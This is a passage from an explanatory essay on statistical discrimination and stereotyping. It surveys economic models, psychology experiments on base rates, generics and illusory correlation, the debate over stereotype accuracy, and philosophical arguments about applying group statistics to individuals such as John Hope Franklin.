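The estimates fall below 70 because a score well above a group's average is more likely to include good luck than bad. The less reliable the test, the more the estimate depends on the group's average, from not at all if the test is perfectly reliable to entirely if it is worthless.

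If the group means are right, these estimates are correct on average. With a reliability of 0.8, people from the second group who score 70 have an average ability of 66. But Aigner and Cain also compare people with the same true ability. Applicants whose ability is exactly 70 will score 70 on average, whichever group they come from, but their estimates will average 68 in the first group and 66 in the second. A member of the lower-scoring group can therefore expect a lower estimate than an equally able member of the other group, even from an employer with accurate beliefs and no ill will.

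Aigner and Cain do not count this as economic discrimination between groups, because each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. They add that the law may define discrimination differently, and that paying people their expected productivity isn't necessarily good social policy. If the groups' averages really do differ, they attribute much of the difference to discrimination before people start work, for instance in schooling.

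Groups with equal averages can also fare differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both groups average 60, but the reliability is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A score of 80 gives estimates of 76 and 70, while a score of 40 gives 44 and 50. The less reliable test helps weak applicants and harms strong ones. These effects cancel out if everyone gets a job, but if the employer hires only high scorers, the second group does worse overall. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that, at the time, the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

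### When the employer's belief about the group is false

The model assumes that employers know the group means. Aigner and Cain thought that serious mistakes about these means would not last, because an employer who overrated one group would overpay its members and lose business to rivals who judged better. They conceded that this would not happen if all employers made the same mistake. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) answer that employers often get little feedback on their decisions and may find it too expensive to learn about a group by hiring more of its members.

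Bohren and colleagues also reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether the cause was dislike or beliefs about group averages, but only 7 tested whether those beliefs might be wrong. Without that test, researchers can draw false conclusions about motives. If two groups are equally productive and an employer pays one of them less, a researcher who assumes the employer's beliefs are accurate must attribute the gap to dislike, even if the employer mistakenly believes that group is less productive.

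To show how this happens, the researchers had 589 online workers in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave details such as nationality, sex and favourite film, but no test results. An employer who hired a worker earned a cent for every question the worker had answered correctly. Afterwards the employers estimated how well each group had done.

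| Group | Average wage offer (cents) | Average score employers estimated | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in India | 32.85 | 34.80 | 36.36 |
| Workers in the US | 30.71 | 32.08 | 37.01 |
| Men | 31.90 | 34.04 | 38.30 |
| Women | 30.85 | 32.14 | 34.98 |

Employers offered Indian workers higher wages than Americans, although the Americans had scored at least as high. The employers' mistaken belief that the Indians had scored higher accounts for the whole difference. A researcher with only the wages and the actual scores would instead infer a prejudice against Americans.

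Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and had them make offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.1 cents. The gap in favour of men grew from about 1.1 to 1.7 cents, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done. So correcting a false belief about a group reduces unequal treatment only if the belief exaggerated the difference. The sums were small and the employers knew that researchers were watching, so the experiment shows that false beliefs can lead to unequal treatment that looks like prejudice, but not how often this happens in real hiring.

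### How people weigh the group against the person

In the puzzle about Steve, the shy and tidy man who may be a librarian or a farmer, people seem to give too little weight to how many men do each job. The Prindle Institute's teacher worked out the base rates for the class. The United States has about two million farmers, of whom 70% are men, and fewer than 150,000 librarians, of whom about 20% are men, so there are at least 45 male farmers for every male librarian. Even if the description is twenty times as likely to fit a librarian, the odds are still better than two to one that Steve is a farmer. Most of the students had thought he was moderately more likely to be a librarian. Psychologists call this mistake *base-rate neglect*. *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* reports that people make more use of the base rate in such problems when prompted to think about it.

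If people neglected base rates in the same way when judging members of social groups, they would rely too little on stereotypes once they knew anything about a person. Anne Locksley and her colleagues concluded something like this in 1980. When their participants read about a man or a woman behaving assertively, the person's sex no longer affected how assertive they judged that person to be. Rasinski, Crocker and Hastie objected in 1985 that this did not prove neglect, because researchers must first work out what Bayes's theorem would require given the participants' own beliefs about men and women.

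The difference that Bayes' rule requires between judgements of a man and a woman can be very small. Suppose someone thinks that 60% of men and 50% of women are assertive, then sees a person do something that assertive people are ten times as likely to do as unassertive people. The probability that the person is assertive should become 94% for a man and 91% for a woman. An experiment could easily miss a gap of three points, so finding no difference is compatible with both ignoring the group's rate and using it correctly.

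Later research also finds that people pay a lot of attention to individuating information. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025) cite a large meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which highly relevant information about a person had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's stated judgements. The correlation for the person's social group was only 0.25, even when participants knew nothing else about the person. Whether people ever really ignore individuating information is an open question, according to Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018). But the correlations in the meta-analysis partly reflect what experimenters choose to show. A researcher can describe one applicant with excellent grades and another with terrible ones, and can't strengthen the participants' stereotypes in the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people give each kind of information the weight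 it deserves.

Judgements that people do not state openly seem to depend more on the group. Many researchers measure these with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly participants sort words and names into pairs of categories. People should respond faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. Cao (2016) used indirect measures in experiments on pairs such as Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Once participants learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, they said so, but their implicit responses still followed the base rate.

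In Rubinstein and Jussim's wider review, the pattern is less stark. Relevant information about a person generally weakened implicit stereotypes, and in some experiments reversed them. In one experiment, participants read college applications from an excellent and a weak applicant of the same race. Their implicit responses, measured by response time, differed between the two by 1 standard deviation, while their stated estimates of intelligence, grades and competence differed by 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations. Rubinstein and Jussim caution that response times may be noisier or harder to shift, and that participants may state whatever answer looks correct.

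People can also give the group weight in their openly stated judgements when it should have none. Cao and his co-authors described the charity's rule to participants and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely various people were to receive an invitation. Male doctors averaged 6.18 and female doctors 4.36; female nurses averaged 5.58 and male nurses 3.70. Men and women in the same profession should have received equal ratings. The researchers call this error *base-rate intrusion*, and they found similar errors for race, nationality and age.

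The wording may have encouraged the error, since the scenario mentioned that more men than women would be invited and that doctors tend to be men. When the researchers removed both statements and made it clearer which people they were asking about, the difference almost vanished (5.76 against 5.51 for doctors and 4.46 against 4.61 for nurses). None of these changes was enough on its own. People can evidently set the group aside when the question is very clear, but outside the laboratory the reminders that two groups differ are still present.

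In the surgery problem, where the base rate does matter, Cao's participants condemned a person who judged the man more likely to be the doctor, but they tended to make the same judgement themselves. People's stated views on using group statistics are therefore a poor guide to whether they use them.

A group's reputation can also affect how people see the evidence. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, showed participants a cluster of dots for a split second and asked them to estimate the number. The number of dots represented the "type" of an imaginary person from either a green group, which averaged 40, or an orange group, which averaged 60. Participants knew both averages and should have combined the relevant one with what they saw, as in the formula for test scores. They gave the group average too little weight, which by itself would have made their estimates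 for the two groups too similar. But they also saw too few dots for green people and too many for orange people, and this error was large enough that the estimates differed too much overall.

The misperception disappeared when participants judged members of only one group. It also disappeared, after some practice, when they saw the dots before learning the person's group. Similarly, a recruiter could try assessing an application before finding out which college the applicant attended.

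## How beliefs about groups become exaggerated and resist correction

A customer who has met a fair sample of a firm's couriers can still misjudge how common a trait is among them. This can happen because people remember some features of a group more easily than others, describe groups without saying what proportion of members they mean, or explain away members who don't fit.

### Remembering what sets a group apart

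When people think about a group, they tend to think first of whatever distinguishes it from other groups. Bordalo and colleagues build a model of stereotypes on this tendency, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the *representativeness heuristic*. The model measures how representative a type of person is of a group by a likelihood ratio:

representativeness = P(type | group) / P(type | comparison group)

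A type is representative of a group if it makes up a larger share of that group than of the comparison group, even if it is rare in both. In the 2010 census, about 17% of Floridians were over 65, compared with about 13% of all Americans. The ratio of the two shares is about 1.3 for people over 65 and 0.95 for everyone younger, so old people are the representative type in Florida.

The model assumes that people have the true shares stored in memory but recall representative types more easily, and so give them too much weight. In one version, a person multiplies each type's true share by its likelihood ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is 0, the beliefs are accurate. The other values of θ below are illustrative.

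| θ | Believed share over 65 in Florida | Believed share over 65 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 13% |
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 5% |

A real gap of four points grows to about twelve, then to nearly thirty. The person correctly believes that Florida is older but overestimates the difference. The distortion can be even greater for rare types. Thieves made up 2% of firm A and 0.5% of firm B, but a customer with a θ of 1 would estimate about 8% and 0.1%.

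This mistake differs from confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. Bordalo and colleagues point out that few red-haired people are Irish, because the Irish are a tiny part of the world's population. Anyone who confused the two shares would therefore *underestimate* how common red hair is in Ireland, where about 10% of people have it.

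If the model is right, beliefs about a group should change when people compare it with a different group, even though the group stays the same. The Irish may seem red-haired next to other Europeans, but next to the Scots they stand out more for being Catholic. To test this, the researchers showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for fifteen seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green. For some participants, the boys wore the same mixture. For others, the twelve boys in green wore blue instead, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue.

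Participants then said which colour was the most common in each group. When both groups wore the same colours, 35% wrongly chose the less common one. When that colour distinguished the group from the other, 46% did. On average, participants also came to believe that the distinctive shirts outnumbered the purple ones, when there was one fewer. (The researchers varied which colours played which part.)

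Five of the six samples that used designs like this one showed an effect in the predicted direction, but only three of five did when the types had a natural order. Still, cartoon shirts have no history or prejudice attached to them, so the experiments suggest that contrast alone can distort people's memory of a group.

Bordalo and colleagues studied real groups using two American surveys in which people gave their own political or moral views and estimated other people's. One survey asked 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives 45 moral questions. The other asked about ten political issues repeatedly between 1964 and 2012 and had more than 20,000 respondents in all. In 109 of the 111 comparisons from these surveys, people believed the two sides were further apart than they were. The average exaggeration was 0.62 points on six- or seven-point scales.

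The size of the error depended on whether a group's most distinctive answers were also common. Conservatives' most common answer on whether it can ever be right to kill a human being was also their most distinctive, and people's estimate of the conservative average was off by only 0.09. Conservatives' most distinctive answers on the moral relevance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable were dismissive ones that few of them gave, and people's estimate was off by 1.06.

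The longer survey may overstate the exaggeration because people were asked to place the Democratic and Republican *parties*, and the researchers compared those answers with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. Parties may really stand further apart than their supporters. But in the moral survey, people were asked about a "typical" liberal or conservative, and the exaggeration was slightly larger, at 0.66.

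### When "some" turns into "most"

People usually pass on their beliefs about a group as generics, such as "that firm's couriers steal", rather than as percentages. Stegenga argues that the same generic can express claims of very different strength. Here are three of his readings, applied to firm A:

| Reading of "firm A's couriers steal" | What it claims | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Some of them do | Yes |
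| Relative | More of them do than in a comparison group | Yes, four times the share at firm B |
| Absolute | Most of them do | No, 98% don't |

An informed listener can often tell what a speaker means by a generalisation. Somebody who hears that mosquitoes carry malaria, and knows a little about tropical disease, won't conclude that most mosquitoes do. But speaker and listener may not share that background, and Stegenga thinks this is how some stereotypes grow. A few cases justify saying only that members of a group can have a trait, or that they are slightly more likely to have it than others, but somebody who hears the claim as it is passed on takes it to mean that most members have the trait.

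Experiments published in 2010 by Andrei Cimpian and his colleagues show how wide the gap can be between how common people assume a feature is when they read a generic statement and how common it must be for them to accept one. The experiments used invented animals, such as "lorches", so that participants had no prior knowledge of them. According to *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022), some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them, while others learned the percentage and judged whether the generic was true. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) report that the average estimate was roughly 95%. Yet people also accepted the same kind of sentence when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feature. Cella and her co-authors found the same asymmetry for invented groups of people.

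One retelling could turn a rate of 30% into one of 95% without anybody lying. Someone learns that three in ten members of a group have a feature and says that the group "is like that", and the listener pictures nearly all of them having it. The listener would need to know something about the group to resist this, so the risk is probably greatest with groups that people only hear about.

People also accept some generics about features that are very rare. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which participants accepted 96% of generics about features that most members have, and 77% of generics like "Sharks attack people". One explanation is that people generalise readily about anything dangerous because failing to avoid a real threat is worse than avoiding a harmless animal. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable* calls this the striking property hypothesis. *The role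 of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three experiments that tested it. Danger made people more willing to accept a generic, but the effect may be smaller than earlier work suggested.

Generics may also depend on contrast, much as memory does in the representativeness model. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes that how acceptable "Gs are F" sounds depends on the share of Gs that are F minus the share in the alternative groups. Because this is a difference rather than a ratio, it is small for rare features even when they are much more common in one group. Theft at firm A is four times as common as at firm B, but the difference is only 1.5 percentage points. On this proposal, "firm A's couriers steal" should sound barely acceptable, unless the seriousness of theft makes up for its rarity.

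The evidence that distinctive features make generics more acceptable is mixed. In the experiments reported in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, distinctive features had this effect only for the second of two categories that participants learned about. This makes some sense, because people can't tell what distinguishes a category until they have another to compare it with.

### Seeing a link that isn't there

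Contrast exaggerates real differences, but people can also see a difference between two groups that behave alike. In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had students read 39 sentences, each describing something a member of "Group A" or "Group B" had done. Group A had twice as many members, but the mixture of behaviour was the same in both groups.

| | Desirable acts | Undesirable acts | Share undesirable |
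|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 31% |

When the students were later asked which group had done each act, they attributed about half of the undesirable acts to Group B, which had committed only a third of them. They assigned the desirable acts nearly correctly. They also rated Group B less favourably. In a second experiment, desirable acts were rarer, and the students attributed too many of them to the smaller group.

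Hamilton and Gifford called this an *illusory correlation* and explained it by distinctiveness. Members of Group B and undesirable acts were both uncommon, so a sentence that combined the two would stand out, and the students would remember it better than the rest. Something similar could happen to people in a majority who seldom meet members of a minority and seldom see anyone behave badly.

In 1991, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler proposed a rival explanation, that the students had read less about Group B. This explanation doesn't require any special memory for rare events. Most acts in both samples were desirable, but the larger sample gave stronger evidence of this. A reader who started from a flat prior and applied the rule of succession to each group would put the chance that the next act is desirable at 19/28, or 68%, for Group A and 10/15, or 67%, for Group B.

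That gap of about one point is far too small to explain what the students did, but forgetting would widen it. A reader who remembered only a tenth of the evidence about each group would arrive at 61% for Group A and 58% for Group B. Cruder methods of judging would widen the gap further. Someone who subtracted each group's bad acts from its good ones would get ten for Group A and only five for Group B, and would prefer Group A by a wide margin.

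Both explanations predict the result of the second experiment, so it doesn't show which is right. The distinctiveness explanation also predicts that readers will remember the four bad acts in Group B unusually well, whereas the smaller-sample explanation requires only that they have learned less about how Group B usually behaves. If the smaller-sample explanation is right, a minority could get a worse reputation than it deserves just because people have met fewer of its members, even if they remember every encounter equally well.

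### Setting exceptions aside

Meeting more members of a group should correct a false belief about it, as long as the observer counts them all. Suppose a customer has met ten late couriers from a firm, then meets ten punctual ones. Starting from a flat prior, the customer's estimated chance that the next courier will be late should fall from 11/12 (92%) to 11/22 (50%). But if the customer dismisses each punctual courier as atypical of the firm (a trainee, perhaps, or someone covering for a friend), the estimate stays at 92% however many the customer meets.

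Psychologists call this *subtyping*. Gordon Allport described it in 1954 as a device for admitting exceptions, by which "the negative rubric is kept intact for all other cases". The excuse may be correct on a given occasion, but a customer who looks for one only when a courier is punctual is selecting the sample by punctuality, so it ends up as biased as the page of complaints.

Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025), in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, set out to predict when people subtype. In their model, an observer sees how several individuals behave and uses Bayes's theorem to compare possible ways of grouping them. A grouping explains the behaviour better when the members of each group behave alike. This alone would favour a separate group for nearly everyone, so the prior favours having few groups. The model also allows a *subgroup*, whose members form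 a distinct cluster but still belong to the larger group.

In one simulation, a model was given ten identical individuals and a newcomer who differed from them to varying degrees. The model put the newcomer in the same group when the difference was small, in a subgroup when it was larger, and in a separate group when it was very large.

In the model, a newcomer who differs slightly from the group hardly changes its average, and one who differs completely has no effect because that person is no longer classed as a member. A moderate exception changes the stereotype most. This fits Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson's earlier finding that moderate exceptions change stereotypes more than extreme ones. Other research had found that contrary behaviour has more effect when it is spread over many members than when it is concentrated in a few.

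Martinez and colleagues tested the model in seven online experiments with 2,268 participants. In the first, participants learned the opinions of eight people on eight political issues by guessing each answer and then seeing if they were right. Seven of the eight people nearly always agreed with one another. The eighth disagreed with the majority on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the issues, depending on the participant. Participants then rated how similar each pair of people was, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many groups each participant saw.

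The next three experiments varied the number of people and issues, told participants that they were judging a group, or used a larger sample. The fifth labelled the people as Democrats or Republicans. The table shows the average number of groups that participants perceived in three of these experiments.

| Share of issues on which one person disagreed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
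| Eight people, eight issues | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| Six people, twelve issues | 1.68 | 1.65 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Six people with a party label | 1.63 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.41 |

At 25%, participants already rated the dissenter as less similar to the others than the others were to one another, but they still saw fewer than two groups on average. The researchers interpret this as subgrouping. They conclude that from about 50%, participants had begun to expel the dissenter from the group. These thresholds are approximate. An average of 1.87 groups means that many participants still saw only one, and the average was about 1.6 even with no dissenter, so the method evidently finds some divisions that the researchers did not create.

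The model also made a prediction about what people expect from the next member. Participants guessed a new person's opinion and said how confident they were. According to the model, their confidence should have fallen as the dissenter disagreed more, because the group looked less uniform, and then risen once they no longer counted the dissenter as a member. In the first five experiments, confidence mostly drifted downwards instead. In the experiment with the larger sample, it did fall and then recover, but by so little that chance could explain it.

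The prediction held only in the last two experiments, which made participants members of the group and varied how many of the other eight people disagreed with them. Martinez and colleagues suggest that belonging to the group made the difference. A simpler explanation is that the eight were unanimous when all or none of them disagreed with the participant, and evenly split when half did. Anyone predicting a ninth opinion should be more confident after eight identical answers than after four of each, whether or not they have expelled anybody from the group.

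Participants also tended to see members of the majority as less alike when there was a moderate dissenter, and often as more alike again when the dissenter was extreme. The model would predict this if the similarity ratings reflect the stereotype. But the researchers thought of this measure only after seeing the results, and the increase in similarity with an extreme dissenter was not always statistically significant. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people separate extreme exceptions from a group, but weaker evidence that doing so restores their confidence in the stereotype.

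### How accurate are stereotypes?

None of this shows how inaccurate people's beliefs about real groups usually are. The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for years that they are often quite accurate. Jussim (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, grants that some stereotypes are false but calls stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects in all of social psychology". Researchers usually test accuracy by asking people to estimate facts about groups, such as incomes or test results, and comparing their answers with census data or other records. Jussim's 2012 book, according to *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), concludes that perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate and often highly so.

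Jussim's side also objects that other psychologists demonstrate a mental process in the laboratory and then presume that it makes people's beliefs false. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, makes this objection and lists illusory correlation among the processes that nobody has linked to errors in ordinary people's stereotypes. This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from experiments on Groups A and B to beliefs about real minorities. It doesn't apply to the surveys of liberals and conservatives, which compared beliefs about real groups with those groups' own answers and found exaggeration nearly every time.

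Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". In the research they review, many studies found beliefs about race and sex roughly accurate, while others found that people overestimated or underestimated the real differences. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for beliefs about age and politics.

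Some critics deny that matching the statistics vindicates a stereotype. Blum argues that "Irish are drunkards" implies that a large majority of Irish people are. A higher rate of alcoholism than in other groups, which a defender might call the stereotype's "kernel of truth", would not establish that. In Stegenga's terms, the higher rate would make the relative generic true, but Blum is pointing out that people who hold the stereotype believe the absolute one. Stegenga thinks that a generic also implies something about why members have the feature, which census figures cannot confirm.

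Whether a belief counts as accurate can also depend on the *criterion*, the fact against which researchers check it. In 2013, men averaged 531 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and women averaged 499. These averages match the direction of the belief that women are worse than men at mathematics, but the two distributions overlap so much that the belief would be a poor guide to any individual. School grades support the belief less, since women have been catching up in mathematics for decades and have overtaken men in school performance overall. If the belief is about inborn ability, neither measure can settle whether it is true, because both also reflect effort and teaching.

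A stereotype can also affect the criterion used to judge its accuracy. If teachers expect less of some pupils and give them less attention, those pupils may do worse, which would make the expectation accurate. Jussim accepts that such *self-fulfilling prophecies* occur, but concludes from the research that they are weak on average and tend not to last.

Even when everyone agrees on the criterion, they can measure accuracy in two ways. Jussim (2019), in *Pervasive Stereotype Accuracy*, reports both correlations and discrepancy scores. A correlation shows whether people give higher estimates where the true figures are higher, and a discrepancy score shows how far their estimates are from the truth. These can disagree completely. Suppose three customers estimate the share of late couriers at four firms:

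| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Correlation with the truth | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | |
| Amira | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 1.00 | 25 points |
| Ben | 25% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 0.32 | 10 points |
| Chloe | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 1.00 | 8 points |

Amira and Chloe both have a perfect correlation, although Amira doubles every rate and Chloe barely sees a difference between the firms. Ben is much closer to the truth than Amira, but his correlation is far lower. Estimates can therefore correlate highly with the true rates and still be exaggerated in the way the representativeness model predicts. In the moral survey, people's estimates followed the true averages closely from question to question but still placed liberals and conservatives too far apart.

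Which measure matters depends on how someone uses the belief. Amira could safely use hers to choose a delivery firm, because she ranks all four correctly. But if she used it to decide whether to wait in for a courier from firm 3, she would expect the courier to be late, and she would be wrong 70% of the time.

Researchers can test the accuracy of a stereotype by comparing the truth with each person's own estimate or with the average estimate of a whole sample, but averaging can hide large errors. Suppose 30% of a firm's couriers are late. If half the customers think 10% are late and the other half think 50% are, their average estimate is exactly right, although every customer is wrong by 20 percentage points. People judge the next courier by their own belief, so the accuracy of a shared stereotype may be a poor guide to how well any one person will predict.

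## Can it be a mistake to apply an accurate statistic to a person?

In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner party at the Cosmos Club in Washington. He had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. During the evening, a white woman called him over, presented her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was eighty and wearing a suit. In his memoir, which Gardiner quotes in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, he says he patiently told her to try a uniformed attendant, since "all of the club attendants were in uniform".

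The woman was wrong to think Franklin was an attendant, but she was right that most black men at the club were. Suppose that 40 black men were in the building that evening and 38 of them were attendants. Someone who knew only that a man there was black should have put the chance that he was an attendant at 95%. In 2011 the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler used the case to argue that people in an unequal society face a dilemma. If they ignore the rates in different groups, they neglect relevant evidence. If they use those rates, they will treat people differently by race, even where the rates differ because of past injustice. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (Babic and Johnson King, 2019) quotes her as writing that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

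Part of the woman's mistake was the ordinary one of overlooking evidence, since she could see that Franklin wasn't in uniform. If a member is a hundred times as likely as an attendant to be out of uniform, the odds that he was an attendant fall from 19:1 to 19:100, a probability of 16%. Gardiner adds that he would have looked very old for an attendant and, as the host of a party, probably didn't behave like one. Anyone who used all this evidence would have concluded that he was a member.

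The dilemma is therefore harder in an imaginary plain-clothes version of the case, in which the attendants wear suits, some of them are elderly, and Franklin's race is the woman's only clue. Here, 95% is the right figure. Is there still anything wrong with what she thinks?

### Believing and acting

One answer is that the woman's only mistake was to order Franklin about. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, reads Gendler as holding that the woman broke no rule of reasoning, because it is rational to believe what your evidence makes very likely, and her evidence made it very likely that Franklin was an attendant. Some philosophers agree that the belief was rational but say it still wronged Franklin morally.

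philosophie.ch's *Don’t rush to judgment!* (2022) gives an objection: Franklin could have complained, "you don't know me!" He would have been complaining about what the woman thought as well as what she did. A defender of her belief could reply that the complaint is fair only if she has forgotten the other 5%. If she keeps it in mind, weighing the costs may be enough to stop her. Suppose that asking an attendant saves her one unit of trouble, and asking a member does him fifty units of harm. The expected value of asking Franklin is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55, so she should wait for someone else. In general, she should ask only if the probability that he is an attendant is higher than

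harm of a mistaken request / (harm of a mistaken request + benefit of a correct one)

which here is 50/51, or about 98%.

So a person can use the club's statistic and still be courteous to Franklin, but this doesn't remove Gendler's dilemma. If 99 in 100 black men at the club were attendants, the same calculation would favour asking him, and the woman would be treating him differently from a white man in the same suit. The calculation also helps only people who think in probabilities. Someone who simply believes that Franklin is an attendant ignores the 5% chance that he isn't, and will hand him the coat check.

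### "Probably" and outright belief

That suggests a different diagnosis, on which the woman did make a mistake in reasoning:

1. To believe something outright, and not merely think it likely, a person needs evidence that rules out the relevant ways of being wrong.
2. A statistic below 100% does not rule out that this member of the group is one of the exceptions.
3. So the woman could rationally think that Franklin was *probably* an attendant, but not that he *was* one.

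Gardiner supports this with an example unrelated to race. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, you may conclude that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow.

Legal philosophers have a similar puzzle. Bolinger describes an event with 500 spectators for which the organisers sold only 25 tickets. Nobody has a record of who paid, but it is 95% likely that Alfred, one of the spectators, didn't. A civil court only needs to find it more likely than not that he didn't pay, yet it seems wrong to fine him, since the evidence counts equally against the 25 people who did.

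A higher probability doesn't necessarily justify applying a statistic to an individual case. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where one company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable just because of its share. But if two companies had equal fleets, only one of them blue, and a witness known to be right 80% of the time reported a blue bus, a court could reasonably hold the blue company liable, although the probability would be lower.

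Philosophers disagree about what the witness adds. One proposal is that good evidence is *sensitive* to the truth: if the bus had been another colour, the witness would probably have reported something else, but the blue company's share of the town's buses would have been the same. Another is that a mistake by a reliable witness would need an explanation, such as bad light, but an accident involving one of the other 10% of buses would not. The club's statistic fails both tests. The woman would have seen much the same mixture of people whether Franklin was a member or an attendant, and his being one of the two members needs no special explanation.

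In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss (2022) defends the opposite view, that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. People also form outright beliefs from statistics outside court, for example that their lottery ticket has lost. *Merely statistical evidence* points out that anyone who thinks belief is irrational in cases like Franklin's must explain why fallible evidence is good enough in other cases. Gardiner replies that the odds against a lottery ticket are far more extreme than almost any statistic about race or sex.

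Bolinger draws a different lesson. Someone who reads about the bus case in bed, decides that the blue company was responsible and goes to sleep doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, but a judge who decided the same thing on the same evidence would have. If so, whether a statistic is enough depends partly on what would happen if the belief were false.

### Raising the standard of evidence

*Moral encroachment* is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. Gardiner names Rima Basu, Mark Schroeder and Sarah Moss among the philosophers who hold it. Applied to the Cosmos Club, their argument is roughly this:

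1. The worse it would be to hold a belief falsely, the more evidence a person needs in order to hold it.
2. A false belief that a black man is staff diminishes him and adds to a long history of similar injustice.
3. The club's statistic would justify a harmless belief, but it does not meet this higher standard.
4. So the woman's belief was unjustified, and rationality and fairness did not conflict.

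Basu adds that race was such a good guide to who worked at the club because of racism, and that someone whose best evidence comes from an unjust policy should look for more evidence. Moss's version depends less on the amount of evidence. She holds that we have a moral duty to bear in mind that a person may be an exception, and that a statistic cannot rule this out. She applies this to beliefs about what is likely as well, so even "he's probably staff" can be unjustified.

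Bolinger's related account concerns *acceptance*, which means taking something for granted. People who accept that Franklin is an attendant stop considering that he may not be, pay less attention to further evidence, and are ready to act. Bolinger thinks they can do this rationally either when the remaining doubt makes no difference to what they should do, or when they have the kind of evidence that entitles them to dismiss the doubt, such as a reliable witness. In the plain-clothes version, a woman who was certain that Franklin was an attendant should ask for her coat, but a woman who was 95% sure should wait. Since her doubt affects what she should do, she shouldn't take it for granted that he is an attendant.

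This depends on setting the harm at fifty units, which may look too high for one embarrassing mistake. Bolinger grants that a single mistake does fairly little harm. But race is visible and lasts a lifetime, and many people use it to guess a stranger's status, so the same individuals suffer the mistake repeatedly. The inference is wrong about Franklin every time someone makes it, even though it is right about 95% of the black men at the club. Barack Obama said in 2014 that every black professional man his age had been handed someone's car keys while waiting for his own car outside a restaurant. Bolinger argues that this repetition limits people's opportunities, and that anyone who knows about it has a stronger reason not to contribute to it.

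On this account, whether someone may make the assumption depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a guest at the club wants a drink and walks towards Franklin, thinking he is an attendant. All the attendants wear nameplates, so the guest will discover the mistake before speaking to him. Bolinger thinks this guest may take it for granted that Franklin is staff. In another variation, Franklin goes to a club's Halloween party dressed as an attendant, and a woman hands him her coat check. He chose to wear clothes that everyone takes as a sign of being staff, so he has little reason to complain.

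Gardiner objects that moral encroachment can make a better-supported belief less justified than one with less support. Moss allows us to believe that a person picked at random from the world's population probably has brown eyes. Brown-eyed people are over-represented in prison, so this is even more likely to be true of a random prisoner. But beliefs about prisoners have higher moral stakes, so the view seems to forbid this belief about the prisoner while permitting it about the person picked from the world's population.

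It could also lead people to hold beliefs that don't fit together. In one of Basu's examples, a waiter called Spencer reads that black diners tip less on average and correctly predicts that a black customer called Jamal will tip below the restaurant's average. Gardiner imagines Spencer applying moral encroachment, so that he believes each white diner will tip above average but declines to believe that anyone will tip below it. This may be kind, but it is irrational, because if some diners tip above average, others must tip below it.

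Bolinger's version avoids much of this trouble because it applies to what people take for granted and not necessarily to the probabilities they assign. Spencer could assign consistent probabilities to everyone's tips and still refuse to treat Jamal's tip as settled. The objections are harder for Moss to answer, because Moss's version covers probabilities too.

Gardiner defends *evidentialism*, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. She argues that any morally wrong belief about a person that rests on demographic information also involves an ordinary mistake about evidence, such as exaggerating differences between groups, ignoring the person's clothes and manner, or treating a guess as settled. In her example, a consultant knows that almost all the women at a firm are administrative assistants. If he has only seen a woman's name on a staff list, he may tentatively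 think she is probably one, as long as he is ready to change his mind.

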